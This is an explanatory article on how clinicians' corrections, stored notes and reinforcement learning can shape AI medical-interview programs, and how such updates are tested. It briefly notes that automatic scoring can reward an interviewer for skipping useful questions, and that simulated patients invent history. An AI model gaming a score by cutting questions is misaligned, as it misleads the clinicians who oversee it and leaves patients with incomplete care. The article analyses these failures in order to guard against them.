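GPT-4 was better than the professionals at explaining why it was asking a question. It did so 5.8 times per conversation, compared with 3.6 for the professionals, and the researchers think this may have encouraged some patients to disclose more. A clinician might well want a separate setting for explanations, especially for questions about family illness, because many patients did not understand why these were relevant.

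These patients were mostly young, and they used a model that is now several generations old. The 2025 study of 45 patients by Li and colleagues also found too few follow-ups, but its 16 chatbot patients are probably the same people as the earlier 16, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. Both studies used the same clinic and prompt, and the two groups of 16 match exactly in sex, age group and education.

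Newer research on empathy is more favourable to AI, but most of it concerns written replies to single questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies of empathy, and in most of them raters found the language models at least as empathetic as physicians. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), another review, reports that the raters were mostly health professionals, laypeople and people standing in for patients. Someone who reads "Thank you for your honesty" once may well find it kind, but the patients in Toronto received a remark like this every minute or two. A clinic that changes its interviewer's tone should therefore ask the patients who used it how it came across. In Boston, Brodeur and colleagues surveyed patients on whether AMIE was polite, put them at ease and listened to them.

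### When should a standard override a clinician's preference?

The program can follow the preferences of the clinician using it on matters of style, where competent clinicians could choose differently without making harm or a missed diagnosis more likely. This usually applies to tone, the amount of sympathy, and how much of the patient's story the program explores once it has the essentials.

Clinicians should not be able to make the program skip essential questions. DSM-5 does not allow a diagnosis of major depression unless the patient has either low mood or a loss of interest, and Jung and colleagues' list marks both as core symptoms. When the program suspects depression, it should therefore ask about both, even if the clinician prefers depth. A clinician's preferences also should not remove questions about current medicines, allergies or immediate danger.

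The wording of standard questionnaires needs protection too. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes a chatbot that collects answers to standard back-pain questionnaires through conversation. A physiotherapist who watched a video of it thought patients would trust it more if they knew who made it and that its questions came from established questionnaires. A clinician could reasonably change how such a chatbot greets patients or responds to a complaint about pain, but if she rewords the questionnaire items, somebody has to check that the scores still mean the same thing.

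Clinicians' habits can also conflict with good practice. Asking two questions at once is a known fault in medical interviewing. Under the Toronto script, both GPT-4 and the professionals were supposed to avoid it, but both did it anyway. The professionals often asked about symptoms and their duration together, and said they did the same with patients face to face. An AI interviewer that learned by imitating them would pick up this habit along with their better follow-ups.

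The psychiatrist's question about school is also a matter of standards, because DSM-5 requires several ADHD symptoms to have been present before age 12. When an adult may have ADHD, the program should ask about childhood even if the clinician who will read the summary hasn't thought of it.

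## How can a clinician give guidance, and to which patients should it apply?

The psychiatrist who had to ask the office worker about school herself could correct the program with one sentence: "When a patient reports poor concentration, ask whether it began in childhood." Jung and colleagues propose letting clinicians write such a correction, demonstrate the question, or move a control such as a slider. Clinicians could also choose whether the correction applies to everyone or only to patients with a particular disorder. The researchers have not built any of this, but people have taught other software by correcting its mistakes.

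### Teaching software by correcting it

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought the idea to researchers who study how people use computers. It describes Crayons, a tool for teaching a computer to pick out something in a camera image, such as a hand. The user painted a few strokes on the hand and a few on the background, Crayons classified the remaining pixels, and the user painted over the mistakes. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce an example in which Crayons at first labeled much of the hand as background. After a correction, it found most of the hand but also labeled some background as skin, so the user had to correct it again.

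*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) applied the same approach to image search. Users created a rule for a category, such as "product photo", by choosing some images that fitted the description and some that did not. The system found which visual properties, such as colour, shape or texture, best separated the two groups, and reordered the search results accordingly. Users could also apply a finished rule to new searches. In an experiment with 12 people, participants needed about 17 example images when they carried a rule over from one search to the next and about 24 when they started afresh. The quality of the results did not differ significantly.

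According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), each correction in such systems takes effect immediately, concerns one aspect of the model and changes it only slightly, so people without technical training can learn by trial and error. They also need a way to undo their errors. In a later CueFlik study that the paper describes, people trained better models in the same amount of time when they could undo changes and return to earlier versions.

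Teaching an AI to interview patients is harder than teaching Crayons to find a hand in an image. Anyone can see at a glance whether Crayons has found the hand, but a psychiatrist may need several appointments and an old school report to establish whether a patient has ADHD. An interview may also have 18 exchanges, and each answer affects the next question, so a poor summary does not show which question caused the problem, and a new question near the beginning can change everything after it. Whether a pixel shows skin has one right answer, but two good psychiatrists could reasonably ask different questions at the same point.

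The psychiatrist also has far less material to teach with. A Crayons user typically labelled around 100,000 pixels by painting, while the psychiatrist may read only a few interviews a day. She could test the program on simulated patients and see within minutes whether it now asks about childhood, but this wouldn't show whether real patients benefit.

### One correction, three modalities

A written instruction works well for specifying when to act and what to do. The psychiatrist can also explain why, which may help the program with cases she did not think of. But the program still has to determine what counts as reporting poor concentration. The office worker wrote about mistakes and missed deadlines and never mentioned concentration, so a program that applied the instruction literally could fail to use it for the patient who prompted it. The program could also ask, "Did your poor concentration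 begin in childhood?" and accept a quick "no" from someone who has not thought about school for years. The psychiatrist could improve the instruction by adding that patients may describe the problem as mistakes, lateness or unfinished tasks, and that the program should ask for examples from school.

To demonstrate, she could open the transcript where the missed deadlines come up and type what she would have said: "What were you like at school? Did your teachers ever complain that you weren't paying attention?" This conveys wording, timing and tone, which are tedious to describe, but not why she asked the question at that point. The program has to infer whether the deadlines, the guilt, the patient's age or the office job prompted it.

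CueFlik shows how such an inference can go wrong. Some users trained it to find "sports action shots". It could not recognise sport, but the results often looked right. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that it relied on properties such as close-ups of people or large areas of a single colour from a player's jersey. These properties were enough because the users had searched for "football" or "basketball", so nearly all the images showed sport anyway. An interviewer that learned from one demonstration might similarly start asking office workers about school. The psychiatrist could prevent some of these mistakes with a contrasting example, such as a patient who feels guilty and exhausted but concentrates well, and whom she does not ask about school.

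A slider is best for matters of degree, such as how much of the interview to spend on the patient's past. A clinician can adjust it quickly and change it back if she dislikes the result. But she can't use it to set a condition, such as "only when the patient has trouble concentrating". If she turns up "childhood history", the program may start asking every patient about parents, schools and early illnesses.

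It can also be hard to predict what a control will do. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people adjusted how strongly a program associated words with topics. Most made the program more accurate, but all had difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words and to understand why changing one affected seemingly unrelated messages.

Sliders are more useful when combined with another way of giving guidance. In CueFlik, users first taught a rule by example and then used a slider to set its weight relative to their other rules. The psychiatrist could likewise write her instruction, add a demonstration or two and use a slider to set the question's priority. People seem to like having a choice of methods. In another study that Amershi and colleagues review, users taught a simulated drone by demonstrating, by giving examples of a concept or by rating what it did. None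 of them relied on ratings alone, and they generally used ratings after trying another method.

### What can the program learn from edits?

The psychiatrist may never open a feedback page, but she will probably correct a summary before it goes into the patient's record. These edits are a fourth modality, which Jung and colleagues do not list. They take no extra work, but the program has to infer from them what the clinician wants and when.

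Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method for doing this with ordinary writing. Their program, CIPHER, works in four steps:

1. It drafts a text, and the user edits the draft.
2. If the user changed more than a little, a language model guesses the preference behind the edits, such as "bullet points".
3. CIPHER saves this guess together with a numerical representation of the source text's content.
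4. For the next text, it finds the most similar earlier ones and adds their saved preferences to the prompt.

The preferences are in plain English, so a user could read a wrong guess and correct it.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, with GPT-4 playing a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with a program that did not learn, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These are large improvements, but the simulated user checked every draft against fixed preferences, mostly about style, and a psychiatrist between appointments is less consistent. CIPHER also treats a nearly unedited draft as a sign that it inferred the user's preferences correctly, but the psychiatrist may have left a summary alone because she had no time to read it.

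Another problem is that clinicians may edit a note using information the software did not have, such as a recent test result or a conversation with a colleague. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 patient encounters in the United States to estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the software's inputs did not support. Most of these researchers have ties to Abridge, which makes software for writing medical notes.

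Suppose the psychiatrist asks the office worker about school and then adds "inattentive since primary school" to the summary. If developers train a model to turn the original interview into the edited summary, they reward it for reporting a childhood history that the interview does not contain, and it may invent one for the next patient. Jeong and colleagues found this kind of effect with partly artificial edits to hospital discharge summaries. Models trained on all the edits produced more unsupported statements. When the researchers first removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal taste, the models kept much of the improvement and remained largely faithful to the records.

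For an AI interviewer, however, an unsupported addition could be the most useful kind of edit, because it may point to a question that the program failed to ask. Although the line about primary school is bad material for training the program to write summaries, it is good evidence that the interview should have covered school. The program can't be sure from the edit alone, since the information could also have come from a phone call with the patient's mother. It could ask the psychiatrist whether the interview should have covered the subject, and a yes would give it a clear instruction.

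### Which patients should the correction apply to?

Jung and colleagues distinguish between feedback that applies only to particular disorders and general feedback that applies to all patients. If the psychiatrist limited the childhood question to ADHD, where it seems to belong, the program would ask it only after flagging ADHD as a possible diagnosis. The program went wrong with the office worker because it never flagged ADHD.

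If she applies the correction to everyone, the program will ask the office worker about school, but it will also ask patients who have no trouble concentrating. It is better to apply the correction based on what patients say about themselves than on the program's tentative diagnosis. The program should ask about school whenever an adult describes trouble concentrating, in whatever words, and has not already said when it began.

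To compare the costs, imagine 100 new patients, of whom 50 describe trouble concentrating. Ten of these 50 have ADHD, and the program suspects it in four of the ten and in nobody else. The childhood question and its follow-ups take four minutes of a 30-minute interview. (These numbers are invented.)

| When the program asks about childhood | Patients asked | Total time | Patients with ADHD not asked |
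|---|---|---|---|
| Only when it suspects ADHD | 4 | 16 minutes | 6 |
| With every patient | 100 | 400 minutes | 0 |
| When the patient describes trouble concentrating | 50 | 200 minutes | 0 |

The narrow scope misses most of the patients the correction should help, although it looks efficient. The wide scope takes 200 minutes in total from patients who have no trouble concentrating. The program could have spent those four minutes per patient on their actual complaint.

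Even the best of the three scopes takes a lot of interview time, because poor concentration is also common in depression, anxiety and PTSD. The program could first spend a minute asking whether the trouble is lifelong, and spend the other three minutes only on patients who say yes or are unsure. If 15 patients do, the total falls from 200 minutes to 95. But the program would drop the subject with any patient who wrongly says no.

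Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that applying feedback too widely can be worse than ignoring it. They tested two simpler methods that inferred a single preference and applied it to every document. For summaries, these methods led to 20% and 35% more editing than no learning. For emails, they reduced editing by 14% and 21%, though CIPHER reduced it much more. The simulated user preferred very different styles for different kinds of summaries, including a children's story for news articles and emojis for research abstracts, which may explain why a single preference did so badly there. Similarly, applying a correction to every patient might do little harm if it is about thanking patients less often, but could waste a lot of time if it is about one complaint.

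CIPHER looks for similar texts to decide where feedback applies, instead of asking the user. This would be risky in an interview, because patients with the same disorder can describe it in very different words, while people with ADHD and people with depression may both write about guilt and missed deadlines. The psychiatrist should therefore choose which patients the guidance applies to, or at least confirm the choice.

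The program could show her some recent interviews in which it would now ask the question and some in which it would not. CueFlik's users made better rules, with fewer examples and in less time, when they saw only the best and worst matches instead of a ranking of all the images. For a medical rule, she should probably also see a few borderline cases, such as a patient who says only that work has become "too much".

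A working clinic would also need finer levels of scope. These go beyond Jung and colleagues' proposal:

- **One patient.** A man who has already described his car accident twice should not have to do so again. The program should apply this instruction to him and nobody else.
- **One clinician.** A psychiatrist who finds expressions of sympathy excessive may want fewer of them in interviews with her own patients.
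- **One clinic.** A sleep clinic may want detailed questions about bedtimes that would waste time elsewhere.

The childhood correction should apply to at least the whole clinic. Applying it only to the office worker would achieve nothing, because the psychiatrist has already asked her the question. If it covered only this psychiatrist's patients, her colleagues' patients would still not be asked.

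### What happens when two clinicians disagree?

Suppose a colleague at the same clinic writes, "Don't ask about childhood in the first interview." The program cannot follow both instructions with the same patient. If it always follows the latest one, each psychiatrist can unknowingly undo the other's correction.

It would help to know why the colleague objects. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort clinicians' reasons for rejecting a program's recommendation into five types: context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability. The colleague might:

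- know something about a particular patient that the program does not (context);
- believe that adults remember childhood too poorly for their answers to be useful (judgment);
- agree with the question but want to save time in a short appointment (workflow);
- work under a clinic rule that a separate questionnaire covers childhood (protocol);
- have little experience of assessing ADHD in adults, and so not know what to do with the answer (capability).

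Only the objection about memory is a disagreement about whether the question is good. The others call for an exception, a shorter question, a check for duplication, or training for the colleague.

Singh and colleagues also explain why a program should not simply follow the majority of clinicians. In their hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they doubt their own ability to manage it. A program that learned from the majority would stop recommending a good treatment. They propose estimating each clinician's skill in the relevant area and giving more weight to the more skilled. But this could dismiss a clinician who is in the minority and right, whereas two colleagues who disagree can explain their reasons to each other. The researchers, who work for a company called Altitude, have not yet published a test of their method.

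If they still disagree, the clinic could give each of them a separate profile, so that the program follows the instructions of whoever will see the patient. This works well for tone and for the choice between breadth and depth, but whether a patient with ADHD gets the childhood question would then depend on who is on duty. Staff also change, and a new resident might inherit a predecessor's profile. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes between learning one user's preferences and learning more general ones from many users, and warns that later users may not share the preferences of those whose edits the system learned from.

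A single rule for the whole clinic would treat patients equally and make their summaries easier to compare. But someone has to choose it, and a majority vote can leave many clinicians dissatisfied. In Jung and colleagues' study, clinicians split ten to nine over breadth versus depth, so a vote would have imposed an unwelcome style on almost half of them.

The clinic could also refer the dispute to a committee, which could look at the evidence and at interviews conducted both ways, but this could be slow. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which biochemists met machine-learning specialists to criticise how a program grouped proteins, then waited for the specialists to adjust it before the next meeting. The specialists found this so inefficient that they developed a method for trying out many groupings in one sitting. Clinicians who wait months for a decision about one interview question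 may stop reporting problems.

The clinic can settle different disputes in different ways. Separate profiles work for preferences, while a clinic-wide rule is better for essential questions such as the one about childhood. A committee is worth waiting for only if clinicians still disagree about such a rule after hearing each other's reasons. Until the committee decides, the program should keep asking the one-minute version of the childhood question, because wasting a minute does less harm than missing a disorder. The colleague could still tell the program to leave the follow-up questions to him.

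## How does a correction change the system?

The psychiatrist wants the program to ask about school whenever an adult describes trouble concentrating. To make it do so, someone has to change the prompt or code around the model, the stored notes, or the model's weights. These options differ in how soon patients benefit, whether the psychiatrist can later read and remove her correction, and what else the change may disrupt.

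### Where can developers put the correction?

The simplest way to apply a correction is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "If an adult describes trouble concentrating, in whatever words, ask what they were like at school." The model may not always follow this instruction, so developers can make the question harder to skip by adding a rule to the code, for instance to keep the interview open until the program has asked about school. The software still has to recognise which patients the rule covers.

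The software adds a stored note to the prompt only when a search finds that it fits the current patient, as Gao and colleagues' CIPHER does with saved preferences. The note could include an anonymous version of the office worker's case. The prompt stays short even if the clinic collects hundreds of notes, but a correction has no effect when the search fails to find it.

To change the model's weights, developers need examples or scores in addition to the clinician's written correction. For fine-tuning, they can collect interviews in which the interviewer asks about school at the right moment. In reinforcement learning, the model conducts practice interviews, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the choices in the higher-rated interviews more likely. The developers would have to make the score depend partly on whether the model asks about school.

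| | Prompt or rule | Stored note | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | In the next interview | In the next interview where the search finds the note | After a round of training |
| Whether the psychiatrist can read it | Yes | Yes, and the software can record when it used the note | No, she can only observe the model's behaviour |
| How to undo it | Delete the sentence or rule | Delete the note | Return to the old weights, which also removes anything else learned since |
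| Which interviews it can disturb | Any | Those in which the search finds the note, rightly or wrongly | Any |

These times don't include testing or any approval that regulators require. A clinic may be able to change its prompt in a minute but still need weeks to test whether the change helped.

### How much do instructions change an interview?

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for the same language model, Qwen3-14B. The minimal prompt told the model to interview the patient, ask one question at a time and stop when appropriate. The detailed prompt told it to explore the main symptom, ask about other symptoms and consider several diagnoses, and then to cover past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol, in that order.

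The researchers tried both prompts with and without the model's "thinking mode", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before each question. Six people without medical training played the patients in 66 primary care cases. Three physicians then checked each transcript against a list of what the interviewer should have asked about. The software ended any interview that reached 15 turns, but the prompts did not mention this limit.

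| Share of items covered | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without thinking | 54.0% | 59.8% |
| All items, with thinking | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Family history, without thinking | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Family history, with thinking | 58.9% | 98.2% |

The detailed prompt raised overall coverage by about 6 percentage points with the model's thinking off and about 12 with it on. The same instructions can therefore help one version of a model twice as much as another, so a clinic that switches models should retest its old corrections.

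When run without thinking, the model covered less family history if the prompt told it to ask than if the prompt never mentioned the subject. Thawinwisan and colleagues observed that the model tended to stay on the topics that came early in the prompt, so it may often have run out of turns before it reached the family. Only 28 cases included family history, so the drop amounts to four cases and could be partly chance. But it shows how a correction could backfire. A sentence about school at the end of a long prompt may have little effect, while one near the beginning may keep the model from reaching another topic.

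The model also left out topics that the prompt did not name. Even with the detailed prompt and thinking, it covered only 45.3% of the social history items. The checklist included occupation and lifestyle, but the prompt mentioned only smoking and alcohol because the researchers wanted to keep the interview focused.

Thawinwisan and colleagues also ran the cases through Ubie's multiple-choice symptom checker. It covered only 51.1% of all items, but 94.7% of those on past illnesses, slightly more than the best language model interviews did. Fixed questions suit anything the program must ask every time, even if they make a poor interview overall.

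This study tested one small model and one detailed prompt, so other combinations could do much better. But *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) reports a similar limit in psychiatry. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, received detailed instructions for taking a history, building rapport and checking for danger, but still left out at least one critical topic in 96.9% of 127 simulated interviews. The measure is strict because a single omission counts as a failure, but the result suggests that detailed instructions do not guarantee a complete interview.

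### What can a program learn from stored cases?

*MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) tests AI doctors that learn from one case to the next. The doctor is a language model that questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and gives a diagnosis. A second language model then compares the doctor's work with the correct answers and writes short cards, such as "IF these symptoms, THEN ask this" for something that worked and "IF these symptoms, AVOID this" for a mistake. Before each later decision, the software adds the three most relevant cards to the doctor's prompt. The psychiatrist's correction would fit on one card: "IF an adult keeps missing deadlines, THEN ask about school."

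The software finds cards by comparing words, giving rare words more weight. In psychiatry, it would therefore risk applying a correction to the wrong patients, as CIPHER would. The collection also grows without limit, so an old card can stay in use after someone has written a better one.

Zhang first ran the doctor through 500 cases without any cards, and it gave a fully correct diagnosis in 9.2% of them. The doctor then went through the same cases three times while the collection of cards grew. On the third pass, it was fully correct in 34.2%, but by then the cards contained lessons from those cases, so the increase may overstate how much the doctor improved.

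The fairer test used 200 cases that had played no part in the learning. The share of fully correct diagnoses rose only from 26.0% without cards to 29.5% with them, and the overall quality score rose from 0.335 to 0.385 out of 1. Neither rise was statistically significant after Zhang corrected for multiple comparisons. The doctor did become clearly quicker, using 5.7 turns per case instead of 6.6.

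Zhang also combined interview quality and length in a single "utility" score, which improved significantly, by 0.048. By the score's formula, more than a third of that improvement came from using fewer turns. Fewer turns are good if the doctor has stopped asking useless questions, but an AI interviewer can also save a turn by skipping a useful question, such as one about school. A clinic should therefore look at completeness and length separately.

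No clinician wrote any of the cards, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with clinician feedback. A psychiatrist might write more useful cards than a language model, but would write far fewer.

### What can a model learn without clinicians' feedback?

Training usually takes more examples than a clinic's staff could provide, so developers have looked for ways to let a model practise on simulated patients and to score its interviews automatically.

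Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe how an early version of Google's AMIE learned partly from "self-play", in which the same model took every role:

1. AMIE wrote a description of a patient with a known disease, using information from web searches.
2. It played both doctor and patient in a typed conversation. As moderator, it also decided when the conversation was over.
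3. As critic, it received the correct diagnosis and commented on the doctor's performance. The doctor then started again with the same patient and tried to apply the comments. This happened twice.
4. The developers filtered out unsuccessful conversations, such as those that ended without an accurate diagnosis, and fine-tuned AMIE on the improved ones. The new version then started again at step 1.

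Each round of AMIE's fine-tuning used 11,686 self-play conversations about 5,230 conditions. AMIE also learned from about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations.

Tu and colleagues then compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in typed consultations with patient actors. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, but AMIE's diagnoses were about equally accurate whether it worked from its own conversations or from the physicians'. The researchers concluded that AMIE was roughly as good as the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that self-play teaches a model to ask better questions than a physician would. It also included no psychiatric cases.

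The researchers also acknowledge that self-play could improve the conversations only to the extent that the critic's instructions described a good conversation. A critic that has been given the diagnosis of ADHD may approve the conversation once the doctor names ADHD, even if the doctor never asked about childhood. To prevent this, someone has to tell the critic that the question matters.

In *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score each question separately. Their method, IGFT, starts from a list of facts in the patient's written history, usually 10 to 15 of them. For each fact that has not yet come up, the software estimates the probability p that the next question will reveal it. The question then earns

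information gain = sum over unrevealed facts of (1 − H(p))

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The software gives extra weight to medically important kinds of facts and adds a score from GPT-4o-mini for qualities such as relevance. At each point in the conversation, the model writes two possible questions, and training makes the one with the higher total more likely.

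As printed, this formula is flawed because entropy is low both when an event is almost certain to happen and when it is almost certain not to. A question with a 95% chance of revealing a fact scores about 0.71 bits for it, and so does a question with a 5% chance, while a question with a 50% chance scores zero. By this measure, a question about the weather could score as well as an excellent medical question. GPT-4o-mini's relevance score may correct some of this. Adding up the probabilities themselves would be simpler and would give the number of new facts a question should reveal on average.

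Verma and colleagues trained two small models on 350 cases and tested them on 98 other histories. They measured F1, which is high only if the finished history includes most of the true facts and little else. On cases like those used in training, F1 rose from 0.368 to 0.408 for one model and from 0.367 to 0.384 for the other. On longer histories from hospital records, it rose from 0.256 to 0.289 and from 0.308 to 0.336.

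The gains are modest, and F1 is an imperfect measure of a good interview. In one of the researchers' examples, the model correctly recorded chest pain and dizziness, but its score fell because it also recorded that the patient had no fever or cough, which the reference history did not mention. Yet a psychiatrist trying to tell ADHD from depression needs to know which symptoms the patient does not have.

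Verma and colleagues point out that IGFT is also limited because, like Zhu and colleagues' APP, it considers only one question at a time. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring whole consultations. The researchers trained a Google model on about 57,000 simulated cases in general medicine, with up to 60 messages in each conversation. Clinicians who did not know which version was which preferred the trained model to the original in 87.6% of 97 cases.

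Schmidgall and colleagues applied the same approach to psychiatry, using 48,243 simulated patients. Training reduced the share of simulated interviews that missed a critical topic from 96.9% to 60.6%. The researchers then asked 32 psychiatrists to play patients and 15 others to grade the transcripts. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one in 76.7% of 60 pairs of interviews.

But the model's median number of turns in interviews with psychiatrists also rose from 8 to 60. On Jung and colleagues' virtual clock, 60 exchanges would take about 46 minutes even if the patient's answers averaged only 20 words. With simulated patients, the trained model had needed only 16 turns, which would fit into half an hour. A team that tested it only in simulation might have given real patients interviews too long for their appointments.

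### What do clinicians add?

A model trained in simulation can learn to ask about childhood onset only if the cases or the scoring rules make it matter. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, clinicians designed the template for the training cases, but a language model wrote the diagnoses and recommended treatments, and clinicians did not review the cases individually. If the language model often leaves school out of its stories about adults with ADHD, the interviewer gains little by asking about it, and training on another 50,000 similar stories will not fix the problem.

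The psychiatrist has information from outside the simulation. She asked the office worker about school herself, so she knows what the answer added to the diagnosis. She also knows how long her appointments last and which questions she would rather ask in person. One comment from her can therefore reveal a mistake that the simulated patients and the scoring program share.

Clinicians can also check the automatic scores. When Schmidgall and colleagues' scoring program and the psychiatrists graded the same transcripts, their scores had a correlation of just under 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The simulation correctly showed that training helped overall, but when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the results, it hardly predicted which cases would improve most (a correlation of 0.09). So if a simulation suggests that an update especially helps patients with ADHD, a psychiatrist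 should read some of those interviews before the clinic relies on that finding.

If the psychiatrist notices that the model didn't ask about school, developers could add childhood histories to thousands of simulated cases and reward the model for asking about them. This would turn one correction into enough material for training, but it would also repeat any mistake in the correction across those cases.

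### How can new training damage an old skill?

A language model uses the same weights for every patient. Suppose developers fine-tune an interviewer only on interviews with ADHD patients. Training makes questions about school and unfinished tasks more likely, but the examples don't train the model to keep asking depressed patients about appetite. The model may therefore get better at interviewing ADHD patients but worse at interviewing depressed patients. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill "forgetting".

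Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older examples with new ones. Each later round of AMIE's training, for example, included its earlier material as well as new conversations. Developers can also keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, as Verma and colleagues did. Removing the additional weights restores the original model, but while in use they can still impair other skills.

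Prompts and stored notes do not change the model's weights, so the model keeps its old abilities, but a new instruction can still interfere with the rest of the interview or take up time. However the clinic makes a correction, its tests should therefore include patients whom the correction was not meant to help.

Zhang measures forgetting by testing the program again on earlier groups of cases after it has learned from later ones:

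backward transfer = average over earlier groups of (score after the last update − score just after learning from that group)

Negative backward transfer means that the program has become worse, on average, at the earlier cases. Suppose an interviewer scores 0.80 on depression after learning from depression cases, and 0.75 on anxiety after learning from anxiety cases. After it learns from ADHD cases, it scores 0.70 on depression and 0.77 on anxiety. Backward transfer is (−0.10 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = −0.04. The average drop looks small, but patients with depression now get a clearly worse interview, so the clinic should also check the scores for each group separately.

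In Zhang's experiment, backward transfer over nine earlier groups was −0.0087 for the quality score, an average loss of less than one point out of 100. This suggests that stored cards cause little forgetting, but fine-tuning could cause much more.

Another of Zhang's experiments shows that a rising score is not enough evidence of learning. The doctor worked through a series of cases in which the middle part contained different combinations of symptoms. With cards, its average score rose from 0.230 to 0.348 in the middle part and then fell to 0.277. Without cards, the score went from 0.238 to 0.345 and back to 0.242, so the rise and fall probably came from easier middle cases rather than from learning and forgetting. At the end, the cards account for a lead of at most 0.035. A clinic can check whether an update improved its interviewer by running an unchanged copy on the same cases.

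### How can a clinic decide which updates to keep?

A program called TCM-SEA tests every change to its instructions and rejects those that don't help. It learns from cases in traditional Chinese medicine, in which a physician identifies a pattern, called a syndrome, from the patient's symptoms, tongue and pulse, and chooses the treatment to match. *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 820 cases from three books about patients whose first treatment had failed and whose later physician explained what went wrong.

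The researchers turned these cases into simulated consultations. The program can take up to ten actions to ask about a type of symptom, request an examination or give its answer. The software looks up each response in the book instead of having a language model play the patient, so no responses are made up. If the book does not contain a response, the software returns "not recorded".

TCM-SEA never changes the language model's weights. It changes only a guidance document in the prompt, which is empty at the start. Each round has four steps:

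1. The program works through 80 training cases and 153 validation cases with its current guidance.
2. The language model compares each failure on a training case with the expert's explanation, and then groups similar failures together.
3. It proposes one small edit to the guidance, or none if the evidence is weak.
4. The program works through both sets of cases again with the edited guidance. It keeps the edit only if the total score falls on neither set and rises on at least one.

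After nine rounds, the program had kept two edits. The researchers then tested it on 141 sealed cases, which it had not used in any round. They also tested a version that had learned only from which parts of its answers were right or wrong, without the experts' explanations.

| Result on the sealed cases | Empty guidance | Learned without explanations | Learned with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
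| Combined score | 61.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Correct syndrome | 53.9% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| Correct main treatment principle | 44.7% | 47.5% | 48.9% |
| Recognised an earlier mistake | 93.1% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Repeated part of the failed treatment (lower is better) | 44.1% | 38.5% | 38.2% |

The combined score rose by 3.7 points with the explanations and by 3.0 points without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the program learns better with experts' explanations, but the evidence is weak. The difference in correct syndromes is fewer than two of the 141 cases, and the researchers give no margins of error. The explanations helped most with cases from a book about inappropriate treatments, where the program chose the right treatment principle in 46.7% of cases with them and 40.6% without. For cases from a book of modern records, it did slightly worse with them, at 56.0% compared with 58.3%.

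Both versions needed experts, because their diagnoses determined which answers counted as right. Such diagnoses are an unreliable standard in traditional Chinese medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which three practitioners examined the same 40 patients and agreed on only 31.7% of them. The scores therefore measure how often the program agreed with the physician in the book and can't show whether a patient would have recovered.

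A physician could read both edits in a minute. The first adds instructions to check that the treatment addresses every part of the syndrome and to drop an approach that has already failed. The second adds instructions to use standard terms and remove irrelevant parts of the treatment. The second edit may have helped partly because the scoring required an exact match with one of 24 standard terms. Neither edit covers what to ask the patient, so TCM-SEA is better evidence that guidance can improve a program's conclusions than that it can improve an interview. Physicians have not yet assessed the guidance.

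### Why can a bad update pass the test?

Reusing the same validation cases in every round makes them a weaker test, because each new edit has another chance to pass by luck. If a useless edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score on each set of cases, it has a 25% chance of raising both scores. If the program proposes nine useless edits, the chance that it keeps at least one is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. This simplified example assumes that the scores vary independently and never stay the same. Wang and colleagues' sealed cases guard against this problem, and the score on them rose after each of the two accepted edits. But if developers use the sealed cases to choose between versions, they need new ones for the next test.

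A good edit can also fail by chance in a single interview, because a language model may ask slightly different questions each time. Developers can reduce both kinds of error by running each case several times and deciding in advance how large a change in the results has to be before it counts.

Like average backward transfer, a combined score can hide damage. After TCM-SEA's first accepted edit, the combined score on the sealed cases rose from 61.8 to 62.9, but the share of cases in which the program recognised an earlier mistake fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.4%. With the childhood correction, a rule based on a combined score could accept an update that greatly improves ADHD interviews but makes depression interviews somewhat worse. The clinic should set separate limits for each group of patients, and for essential questions such as those about mood and current medicines.

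Simulated patients can also spoil such a test. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports that in pilot tests, the simulated patient invented medical history and revised it during the interview. If a simulated patient with depression invents a memory of trouble at school, the childhood question will look more useful than it is. The researchers had their software look up stored facts about the patient before each reply. Wang and colleagues' lookup method is stricter, but it can't show whether a real patient would understand the question or want to answer it.

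## Does clinicians' input make AI interviewers better?

An update that passes a clinic's tests on stored cases or simulated patients may still do little for real patients. Stronger evidence would come from giving some patients an interviewer that clinicians had helped improve and others the same interviewer without the clinicians' input. Clinicians can help design the interviewer, set the standards for training and testing it, or correct its work after release. The largest study, of more than 2,000 patients in China, looked at clinicians' input during design.

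### How clinicians and patients shaped PreA

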